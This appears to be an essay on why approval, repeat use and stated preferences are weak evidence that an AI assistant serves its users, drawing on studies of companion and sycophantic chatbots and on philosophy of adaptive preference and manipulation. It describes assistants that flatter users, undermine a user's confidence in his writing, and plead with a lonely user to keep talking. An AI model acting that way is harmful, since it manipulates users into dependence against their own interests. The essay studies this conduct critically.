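Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue with it. The two normally go together, but they can separate, and a person may then pursue something more while enjoying it less. Carla's habit may be an example. This is a reason to doubt that repeat use is a better guide than a first impression, even though people usually stop using things that disappoint them.

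Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether the same separation occurs with AI. They made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adding to its internal activity a steering vector, which is a set of numbers that pushes its answers in a chosen direction. The versions ranged from warm to cold and formal. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user as a friend might. The researchers call the warm versions relationship-seeking and the cold ones relationship-avoiding.

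They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the versions for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time. People rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

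Wanting, by contrast, increased, as measured by asking people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and although it grew in every group, it grew faster with the warmer models. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also scored about 6 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

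The change in ratings supports the explanation that approval is a passing reaction. A developer who collects ratings after one session would see an advantage for the warm models nearly three times as large as the one that remained after four weeks. The growing intention to seek companionship fits a different explanation, that the assistant partly produces the wish for more of it. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they can attribute the difference in that wish to the model's behaviour.

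The evidence on attachment is more mixed. Sadness increased mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something that is good for them. The protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o are ambiguous for the same reason. At the end of the study, participants could give up some of their time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation, but on average they were no more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones.

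Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 45%, both rose. Another 23% wanted the assistant more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. The groups reflect only the direction of change, and a small shift may be enough to change someone's group, so these participants were not necessarily dependent. The comparison between versions is more useful. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When emotional conversations with a warm model were compared with political ones with a cold model, there was one more for every 11 people.

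After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to loneliness, anxiety, depression or general well-being. They improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect also faded.

None of this directly measures autonomy, since a user can be attached to an assistant and keep their own judgement. The researchers also set the schedule for conversations with the assistant, so the study can't show who would have come back unprompted. It does show that people's wish to continue can grow while their enjoyment falls, so an overseer can't treat frequent use as proof of satisfaction.

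### When approval grows with use

A sycophantic assistant can keep its appeal for weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal problems. The sycophantic assistant kept its advantage in helpfulness ratings, and people felt increasingly understood by it, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. A developer who waited three weeks to ask for ratings could therefore still get ones that favour sycophancy. People may tire of a chatbot's jokes and claims about its feelings sooner than they tire of its agreement.

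These users were also more inclined than the neutral group to take personal problems to the assistant, almost as readily as to close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that real conversations seemed less satisfying because the assistant made people feel almost as understood as friends and family did. In a shorter experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made people expect that getting a friend or relative to understand them would take more effort.

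In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 992 people who asked an assistant for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Each day, people found it a little more useful and competent, felt closer to it and became more willing to act on its advice. Their ratings of the appropriateness of its responses did not change. They may have learned to ask better questions, or the assistant may have seemed more capable because they were used to it.

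The researchers mainly wanted to study personalisation, so the assistant remembered earlier conversations in one group, had participants' answers to a long questionnaire in another, and had no personal information in the third. Approval rose in all three. People in the first and third groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those in the questionnaire group did not. Every participant used an AI, so something else, such as five days of thinking about difficult relationships, may have caused the decline.

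If the decline is real, it affects how an overseer should interpret a returning user. Someone who goes back to a restaurant usually has the same other restaurants to choose from as before, but someone who goes back to an assistant may do so partly because earlier visits made the alternatives less attractive. Returning then shows a preference for the assistant over friends as the user now sees them, which is a weaker endorsement than it looks. Ben is an extreme case, because the alternative his assistant made less attractive was his own writing.

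### Following advice without feeling better for it

People act on what assistants tell them, and a developer could argue that this is stronger evidence of value than any rating, since acting on advice takes effort. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people benefit from following it.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed their hobbies.

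Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with about 60% of those who had talked about hobbies. People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed the advice even when a model had rated it as highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared, and well-being in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level. People who had followed advice said it had made them feel better, but those who had followed advice about hobbies said so just as strongly.

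A person can have good reasons to follow advice that does nothing for their mood, such as wanting to treat a sick parent fairly. One short conversation may also not be enough to change anyone's well-being. Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and the advice was rarely dangerous, partly because the researchers filtered it. But the results do undercut the inference that people who follow advice benefit from it. If Ben sends every script, that shows how much the assistant influences him, but an overseer needs separate evidence that the scripts help him.

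### What an overseer can infer from a rating

A developer with many ratings from similar users can establish which of two versions of an assistant people like more at first. A developer who ignored this information would build worse assistants.

Ratings are much less useful for finding users like Ben. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of rated conversations carry a risk of disempowerment, and that users approve of 85% of those but 80% of rated conversations overall. The share of approved conversations that carry the risk is then 0.05 × 0.85 / 0.80, or about 5.3%, which is barely higher than the 5% among all rated conversations. It would therefore be wrong to treat a thumbs up as a sign of either risk or safety.

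A thumbs down accompanied by regret is more informative, because the user has noticed something and objected to it. An overseer should follow up on such complaints, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that nothing is wrong, since people who hold a false belief or mistake agreement for impartiality see no reason to complain.

Combining ratings with patterns of use can help a little more. If someone uses an assistant more often while rating it lower, they may want it more even though they like it less, and the overseer has a reason to ask whether they are happy with the habit. This comparison might identify Carla, but it would miss Ben, who likes the scripts as much as ever. It also could not show whether Ana would still want the scripts if she knew everything the overseer knows.

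## Comparing what people choose with what they want on reflection

Carla decides on Sunday to write to her partner herself this week, but on Monday evening she uses the assistant instead. The usage data include only Monday's choice. To find out what people like her want on reflection, researchers have modelled how a person's decisions can conflict and run experiments that change when and how people choose.

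### When more use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from how much the guest eats. The company in the paper's model has the same problem, because it tries to make its users as well off as possible but can observe only how much they use its product.

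The model divides each user's decisions between two systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item the user has just seen, such as a post or a video. If the item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 looks ahead and takes into account that system 1 will sometimes keep the user there too long.

The outcome depends on four quantities. An item is worth *v* to system 2 on average, and the time spent on it would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. Each item triggers system 1 with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the item's moreishness.

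System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the user gains *v* − *W* from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. The user gets nothing from these and loses *W* each time. Therefore:

- average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

A higher *p* makes sessions longer and the user worse off. Suppose that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8.

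| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Above 0.83 | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |

A company that tried these versions in turn would see use rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. But long sessions can also be good for people. If *p* is 0 and *q* is 0.875, sessions again last eight items but the benefit is 8 instead of 2, so the company can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

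Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most-used version is not the most beneficial one, at least one of two things must be true. The most-used version is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. An assistant that writes forty replies may be doing the second if one conversation about what the user wants to say would have been enough.

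The model fits a feed of videos better than a chat. Carla has to paste in each message from her partner, which gives her a moment to reconsider, although stopping is harder if the assistant ends every reply by offering to write the next one. The model also assumes that people predict their own lapses correctly. Someone who underestimates them could keep returning long after the benefit has fallen below zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, without arguing for it, that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones.

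### Choosing in advance

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that let people limit their app use in advance. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers. Some of them could also set daily limits for each, starting the next day. Although nobody paid them to, 89% set limits, and they used the apps 22 minutes a day (16%) less than people without the feature. They were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep it for three more weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected to follow their plans without help.

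The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. That is about twice the reduction people achieved with the limits, so the figure depends on the model's assumptions as well as on what participants did. The estimates also varied widely between people, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them to more than 100 minutes for 13%. People can use something more than they would like and still get a lot out of it, so overuse does not mean that they would be better off without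 it.

### Wishing that everyone would stop

People can also keep to their plans yet dislike the situation that makes those plans sensible. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The answers could lead to real offers, so students had a reason to be truthful. Users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate TikTok and $47 to deactivate Instagram. By the usual standard, these amounts mean that the platforms were making users better off.

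The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. In that case, the average user would pay $24 to get everyone off TikTok and $6 to get everyone off Instagram. These answers are consistent with the earlier ones because students wanted to be on the platform if others were, mostly for fear of missing out, but would have preferred that nobody was.

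The results depended on how the researchers asked, though. In the payment questions, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Each platform therefore had a majority against it on only one of the two measures. People may have meant both answers, since the payment questions covered four weeks on one campus rather than the whole world.

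Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, applied a similar method to AI. They asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child's education. The amount rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Some parents also learned of a field experiment in which students who had used AI did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. Learning this made them more likely to prefer a world in which no students used AI (57%, compared with 44% of other parents), but it had almost no effect on what they would pay for their own child's subscription.

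Giving people the missing facts may therefore change what they want for everyone but not what they choose for themselves. The same could happen in a relationship. If Carla's partner also uses an assistant, each may want scripts only because the other's messages are so polished. Both might prefer that neither used scripts, but their choices would not show it.

### Two weeks without a chatbot

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparable experiment on chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Although most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, those who took the longer break became less lonely than the others and met more people in person. Some said they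 had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. The effect on loneliness was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the researchers found no effect on mood or general well-being.

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had taken the long break were still less lonely and now reported feeling more competent and autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. The evidence on autonomy was borderline, and feeling autonomous is not the same as governing one's life. But an overseer who asked people only on the last day of a break might miss effects that they report later.

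These participants also said they were using AI less than the others. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Perhaps people wanted to cut down and failed, as Carla does, or liked to think they had cut down. There may also have been a real reduction that went undetected because fewer people shared their records.

A trial of AI help in chess gives stronger evidence that people's use of AI can conflict with their aims. More than 200 students trained for 12 weeks with AI tips at key moments, and some could also request help whenever they liked, as one of the researchers explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Those who could request help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the rest. The first group knew they were relying on it too much, yet their requests rose from about five a game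 to eleven.

People can know that a habit has a downside without wanting to give it up. A student might accept slower progress in return for more enjoyable games. But here, many students said that pressing the button made training less rewarding, so enjoyment does not easily explain why they pressed it more.

### How the tests can mislead

An overseer could ask Ben to rate the scripts again after a month. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a later rating can differ. People shopped with help from a chatbot that the researchers had trained on simulated customers' immediate approval. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot 3.74 out of 5 on average. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirements, and the average fell to 2.65. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%. The researchers trained another chatbot on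 feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. Its average rating hardly changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and the regret rate was 23%.

The ratings fell because people learned a fact, not because time had passed, so a month's delay alone would probably not change Ben's rating. The shoppers also had a clear requirement, such as a certain screen resolution, but there is no such standard for handling a quarrel. A partner may forgive a bad message or resent a good one, so a later rating partly depends on luck. It may also depend on which option the person chose, since *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, especially if they had been unsure at first.

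Letting people set limits in advance helps those who know they have a problem. It would do little for Ben, who doesn't think he has one, and even the participants in the social media experiment consistently underestimated their future use. Allcott and colleagues also guided participants in setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and they expect that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. Most major platforms and devices already offer such limits, but few people use them. The guidance may have helped people express what they wanted, or it may have influenced their answers.

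It is also hard to decide how strict a limit should be. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes such tools as enforcing the present self's wishes on the future self, and asks whether a commitment still works if it is too easy to override. But a limit Carla cannot override may stop her on the one night when she really needs help, which she could not have foreseen on Sunday.

The amount of money people demand to give up a product can reflect dependence as well as benefit. *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked representative samples of American adults how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median was $11.40, so a minority with very high demands raised the average. Some of them may benefit greatly from chatbots, while others may be unable to manage without one. Carla might ask for more than Ana because Ana can write her own messages.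 An overseer who treated the price as a measure of benefit would then conclude that the scripts are better for Carla. The price also depends on income and, as the TikTok results show, on whether other people are giving up the product too.

A break interrupts the habit, but only some people agree to take one. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who would accept $40 a week to stop, which excluded anyone who wanted more. A break can also change the person. After a month of writing her own messages, Carla may be better at it and enjoy it more. The overseer then learns from her answer what she wants with that skill, which may differ from what she would have wanted on reflection without it.

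Another problem with all these tests is that people partly form their preferences while answering. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people are more favourable to a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the odds are the same. An overseer should therefore test a preference in more than one way. If Carla sets a limit, keeps it when she could override it, and is still glad of it after a break, a flaw in any one test is unlikely to explain all three results.

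### What a fully informed person would want

These tests are attempts to approximate what Harsanyi called informed preferences. Philosophers who define a person's good by such preferences hold full-information accounts.

Peter Railton gave one of the best-known accounts of a person's good as what a fully informed version of them would want them to want, in "Moral Realism" (1986). In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him.

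Railton asks what an informed person would want his actual, uninformed self to want, rather than what he would want for himself. The difference matters for Ben because a fully informed Ben would already know whether he can write a good message and would not need to find out. He might still want the actual Ben to write a few and see how his partner responds.

David Sobel objected in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that nobody could have all the knowledge required. To compare two lives, a person has to know what each is like from the inside. Descriptions may not convey this, and living one life after another changes what the later ones are like. For instance, people who grow up in a closed religious community don't know how other lives feel, and someone who has already lived several others cannot experience that ignorance. The person could forget each life before starting the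 next, but would have to recall them all at the end, and it is unclear why the opinion they form then should be authoritative.

Connie Rosati objects in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that a person would need different abilities, and probably a different character, to take in so much information. That person might be so unlike Ben that he could reasonably ask why their advice should matter to him.

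Both objections are strong against using full information to define a good life, but weaker against an overseer's more modest use of the idea. Ben only needs to see the assistant's hints, reread some messages he wrote before he began using it, and perhaps learn what his partner thought of them. He can do this without knowing what every possible life is like, and it would not make him a stranger to himself. The objections apply more as an overseer moves from specific facts towards judging whether a life with an assistant is better than one without.

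### Experiences that change the standard

L. A. Paul raises a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all say they love it and would never go back. But they judge by a vampire's values, which someone who is still human has no obvious reason to adopt. Paul argues that real decisions, such as whether to have a child, can have the same structure.

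A person facing such a choice can't settle it by asking which option they will be happier with later, because each option may change them into someone who approves of it. Surveys of people who have already chosen have the same limitation, because they measure how satisfied those people are by their current standards, not whether someone with different standards should want to come to share those standards. Paul suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

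Two weeks without ChatGPT or a month of scripts is probably not transformative in this sense, but several years might be. Someone who has let an assistant handle every difficult conversation may come to judge a relationship by how smoothly it runs. Someone who has struggled through those conversations may care more about being known by their partner. Both could sincerely say they had chosen well, so an overseer could not tell from their answers which way of life a new user should want.

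### Why reflection should count for more

Someone could object that the overseer has no right to side with Sunday's Carla over Monday's. Sunday's Carla does not have an upset partner waiting for an answer, and she may be making plans that flatter her idea of herself while leaving someone else to bear the discomfort. The estimate that 31% of social media use comes from self-control problems also depends on treating the earlier plan as the true preference. Watson objected to Frankfurt that a desire gains no authority just by being about another desire, and the same objection applies to a desire formed at a calmer time.

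The objection is right that calmness alone gives a preference no authority. Reflection deserves more weight when it corrects a mistake that the person would have recognised as one at the time. The shoppers who regretted their purchases had been asked to find an item with a particular feature, and they wanted that feature as much before buying as afterwards. Lonnie wants to feel better both before and after he learns about the milk. In both cases the later judgement serves an aim the person already had, so it doesn't overrule their earlier self.

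Sometimes Carla knows the same facts on both days but gives different weight to the relief she feels on Monday and the wish to speak for herself that she has on Sunday. The overseer then has no neutral reason to favor what she wants on Sunday. Monday's relief is also part of her life, and someone who always followed their plans would miss small pleasures like eating a chip at a party. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend removing the bowl of chips.

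The overseer can still make it easier for Carla to decide. In the social media experiment, some participants could extend a limit only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. Allcott and colleagues reason that if temptation fades quickly, even a short wait brings the choice closer to what the person prefers. A similar wait would leave the decision to Carla on Monday. If she waits and still wants the script, the overseer has good reason to accept that she does, at least for that night. If she usually closes the assistant during the wait and is later glad she did, her choices on Monday also support the plan she made on Sunday.

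Ben would wait the twenty minutes and ask for the script. He would give the same answer on Sunday, on Monday and after a month. This shows that his preference is stable, but not how he came to have it.

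## Telling a person's own preference from an adapted or manipulated one

A wish's origin doesn't by itself discredit it. Someone who took up chess only because it rained all summer can still love chess. But the origin of Ben's wish for scripts affects what an overseer can conclude from it. Ben wants scripts because he thinks he writes badly. If the assistant would have hinted at this however well he wrote, his belief isn't evidence about his writing, and his wish for help isn't evidence that he needs it. The origin also limits who can appeal to the wish. A developer whose assistant talked Ben out of writing can't defend the assistant by pointing out that he no longer wants to write.

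### The fox and the grapes

The same problem can arise when nobody is influencing the person. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" for such cases in 1983. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), the reissued chapter on the subject, challenges utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects to go without them, so his preference can't justify keeping them from him.

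Elster objects to only some adjustments of this kind. He contrasts sour grapes with deliberate character planning, in which a person recognizes that something is out of reach and tries to want it less. The fox's change of mind happens without his knowledge and relieves the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. Elster quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who wrote that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if it did not depend on an illusion about the grapes. Without the illusion, the fox would admit that the grapes were probably sweet and try to stop craving them.

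Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning differs from sour grapes in leaving a person with a coherent set of preferences. In the fable, the fox presumably still likes ripe red grapes in general, which is hard to reconcile with his low opinion of the bunch he can't reach. An overseer can look for such a mismatch by asking about a person's other preferences, without having to work out how the doubtful one arose.

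### Adapting to a bad life

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea of adaptive preferences to poverty and the oppression of women. Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation often learn to enjoy small mercies and stop hoping for more, so their reported happiness hides how badly off they are. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes such people as having a higher level of well-being than their circumstances warrant. Some of the people Sen and Nussbaum had in mind had never known anything better, so unlike Elster's fox, they had never formed a wish they could give up.

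Nussbaum, who discusses adapted preferences in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), has described malnourished women in rural India who did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme told them about nutrition. She proposes judging a society by what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well and move about freely, and not only by whether they are satisfied.

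The philosopher Serene Khader worries that this way of thinking belittles the people it is meant to help. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she quotes researchers who say that girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble finishing school because they can't negotiate and make decisions about their lives. Attributing the problem to the girls' psychology makes it easy to overlook other possible causes, such as school fees.

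In a 2011 book, Khader argues that the trouble with adaptive preferences is that they do not lead to flourishing lives, according to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Khader sees the people who hold them as agents making reasonable choices from few options. Roughly, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and would probably change in better ones. Khader wants outsiders to work out with the person what should change.

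*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. There is nothing wrong, for example, with a runner coming to prefer swimming after injuring a knee. Bruckner's test is whether the person would endorse the preference if they reflected on it, even if they never have.

This works well for the swimmer, who knows what running is like, but less well for the women in Nussbaum's example. Their appraisal had adapted along with their wants, and reflection alone would not have told them about nutrition. Khader's standard avoids this difficulty because it depends on the life a person leads, but whoever applies it needs a defensible view of what basic flourishing includes.

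### A lonely user

Dora works nights in a town where she knows nobody. After months of trying to make friends, she talks to a chatbot every evening before her shift and says she prefers it to people.

Dora may have concluded that people are dull, though she has learned only that they are busy when she is free. This would be sour grapes, and one sign of it would be that she still counts her sister's visits among the best days of the year. Or she may know exactly what she is missing and have decided not to grieve over it until her shifts change. This is character planning, and an overseer has no reason to discount it.

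A third possibility is that Dora would swap the chatbot for one good friend, and by "prefer" she only means that it is the best company she can get. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues that forced choices like this are not adaptive preferences. Its example is a woman who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl's survival depends on her marrying a man with money. Offering this woman counselling would be a mistake, because her judgement is sound and the problem is her terrible options. An overseer who tried to correct Dora's attitude would make the same mistake.

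In all three cases, taking the chatbot away would remove one of Dora's poor options without improving the others. Khader's account suggests adding options, for example by having the assistant offer to look for people who keep similar hours, if Dora would like that. Whether anyone needs daily human company to flourish is debatable, since some people are content with very little. But unlike the theories of autonomy that test a person's values, Khader's approach treats Dora's choice as autonomous, so an overseer still has to justify overriding it.

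The chatbot may also have helped shorten the list. If its constant agreement has made friends seem like more effort, as it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, then the chatbot she now prefers is partly the cause of her low opinion of human company.

### What counts as manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of reasons to give her. Noggle lists ten tactics Irving might try instead, including charm, nagging, guilt and threatening to sulk. Irving might also make Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice, which is close to what Ben's assistant did. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common.

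*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions in a way that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. One of its examples is a martini lover who shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person aren't being manipulative, because the person can see what they are doing and take it into account. Other friends know the person worries about gaining weight, and post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will come across them. This is manipulation, even if the articles are accurate and the person agrees that it is better not to drink, because the person is following the friends' plan while feeling that the decision is their own.

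The assistant's influence on Ben may have been hidden even though he could read every one of its hints. Susser and colleagues' definition of hidden influence includes influence that undermines assumptions people can usually rely on. Ben assumed that comments about his writing were responses to it. If the comments would have been the same whatever he wrote, he did not understand what was influencing him.

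An obvious objection is that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that if people can't resist such pressure, it is coercion, and if they can but don't, they have simply acted on bad reasons. This reply doesn't account for many ordinary cases. Suppose Dora's chatbot answers every goodnight with a plea not to be left alone. She sees exactly what it is doing and stays another hour anyway. Nobody forced her, but saying she acted on a bad reason hardly explains what is wrong with the plea.

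Some philosophers therefore define at least part of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers the plea but not Ben's hints. Others define it as trickery that leads someone into a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, which covers the hints but perhaps not the plea. Noggle has since proposed that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, such as adopting a faulty belief or feeling, or acting against their own better judgement. His account covers both cases, and might also cover Carla if the assistant ends each reply with an offer she has resolved to refuse. It is less convincing when someone gives in to a sulking friend to keep the peace, since giving in may be sensible.

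The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he suggests that manipulation is influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. His test in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) was whether an influence "sufficiently" engaged that capacity. Susser and colleagues objected that the word "sufficiently" makes the definition depend on a value judgement. Police officers who trick a kidnapper have presumably engaged his powers of reflection as much as they ought to, but they have still manipulated him.

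Sunstein also argues that people should define manipulation before deciding when it is wrong, because it may sometimes be justified, as when someone manipulates a spouse for the sake of the spouse's health. Similarly, if the assistant manipulated Ben, his liking for the scripts is poor evidence of what is good for him, but what anyone may do about it is a separate question.

### Whether an assistant can manipulate without meaning to

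Perhaps nobody intended Ben to lose confidence, and the assistant may have no intentions at all. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intention, because people know that many causes of their moods and choices escape them but don't expect someone to be secretly meddling. A week of grey skies might also lower Ben's confidence, but that wouldn't be manipulation.

Software that learns from results is harder to classify. Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* includes a test case in which a platform's AI learns which videos each user is likely to click on. The company wants to maximise engagement, and some users, including many teenagers, seem to become addicted, but no one at the company picked a video to hook a particular teenager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm that tries out variations of an interface and keeps those that increase some targeted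 behaviour. It could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

Some philosophers would say that such systems manipulate only in a loose sense. Michael Klenk's definition can include them, because it treats manipulation as influence exerted without regard for whether it reveals real reasons to the person. Another suggestion is to blame designers who did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. Both approaches seem better than comparing the systems to the weather, because a developer chooses what to reward in training and can examine the system's outputs.

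Whether anyone intended the hints makes very little difference to whether Ben's preference is his own. They would have weakened his confidence in the same way, and left his belief about his writing equally unreliable, whether a person planned them or a training process happened to favour them. Intention matters more when an overseer has to decide who is to blame.

### Influence the user knows about or asks for

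Dora knows that she is talking to a machine. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that this knowledge gives users little protection, because a chatbot can still reinforce someone's low mood over weeks or months. He is particularly concerned about isolated people who have nobody else to advise them. His argument is legal rather than experimental, but it fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that replies influenced people just as much when they thought an AI had written them. Dora may also know that the chatbot influences her without knowing how it does so, for example that conversations last longer when it mentions how rarely her sister calls.

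Other users ask to be influenced. Sunstein notes that a smoker who desperately wants to quit may benefit a great deal from manipulation. Similarly, someone might tell an assistant to do whatever it takes to stop them from texting an ex. They would not recognise each trick as it worked, so by Susser and colleagues' account they could still be manipulated, but toward an aim they had chosen.

In a similar case from Noggle's survey, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. This seems to support her autonomy, but it also seems that he should have found an honest way to do it if he could. Sunstein likewise thinks that well-meant manipulation is open to objection, certainly when people have not consented to it.

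A user who invites some behavior from a chatbot hasn't invited everything it does. Dora asked for affectionate company, but she didn't ask the chatbot to make her feel guilty for going to bed.

### Three questions about where a preference came from

Philosophers haven't agreed on what makes a preference a person's own, but an overseer has to judge cases before they do. It may be enough to ask whether the person would endorse the process that changed their preference if they saw it, whether it left them able to revise the new preference, and whether whoever influenced them benefits from the change. Education, therapy and falling in love are good tests of these questions because they also change what people want, usually without making the new wants any less their own.

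Asking about endorsement is close to Christman's test of whether someone would have resisted a desire's development if they had paid attention to it. Sunstein observes that the mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterwards. Therapy generally passes, because clients can ask what the therapist is doing and why. Schooling is harder to judge. Children may hate learning to read and be grateful for it as adults, but their schooling helped to form the standards by which they judge it. Thoroughly indoctrinated people are grateful too, so gratitude alone doesn't distinguish schooling from indoctrination.

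Love poses a different problem for the endorsement test. Someone who learns that they fell for a colleague because of a broken lift and some carefully delayed replies might be embarrassed but still think the love was just as real. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that romance often involves manipulation and may even require it. Endorsement is therefore a useful test of a recent and limited influence, such as the hints Ben saw, because he can judge them by standards he already had, but it is a poor test of anything that has shaped a person's standards.

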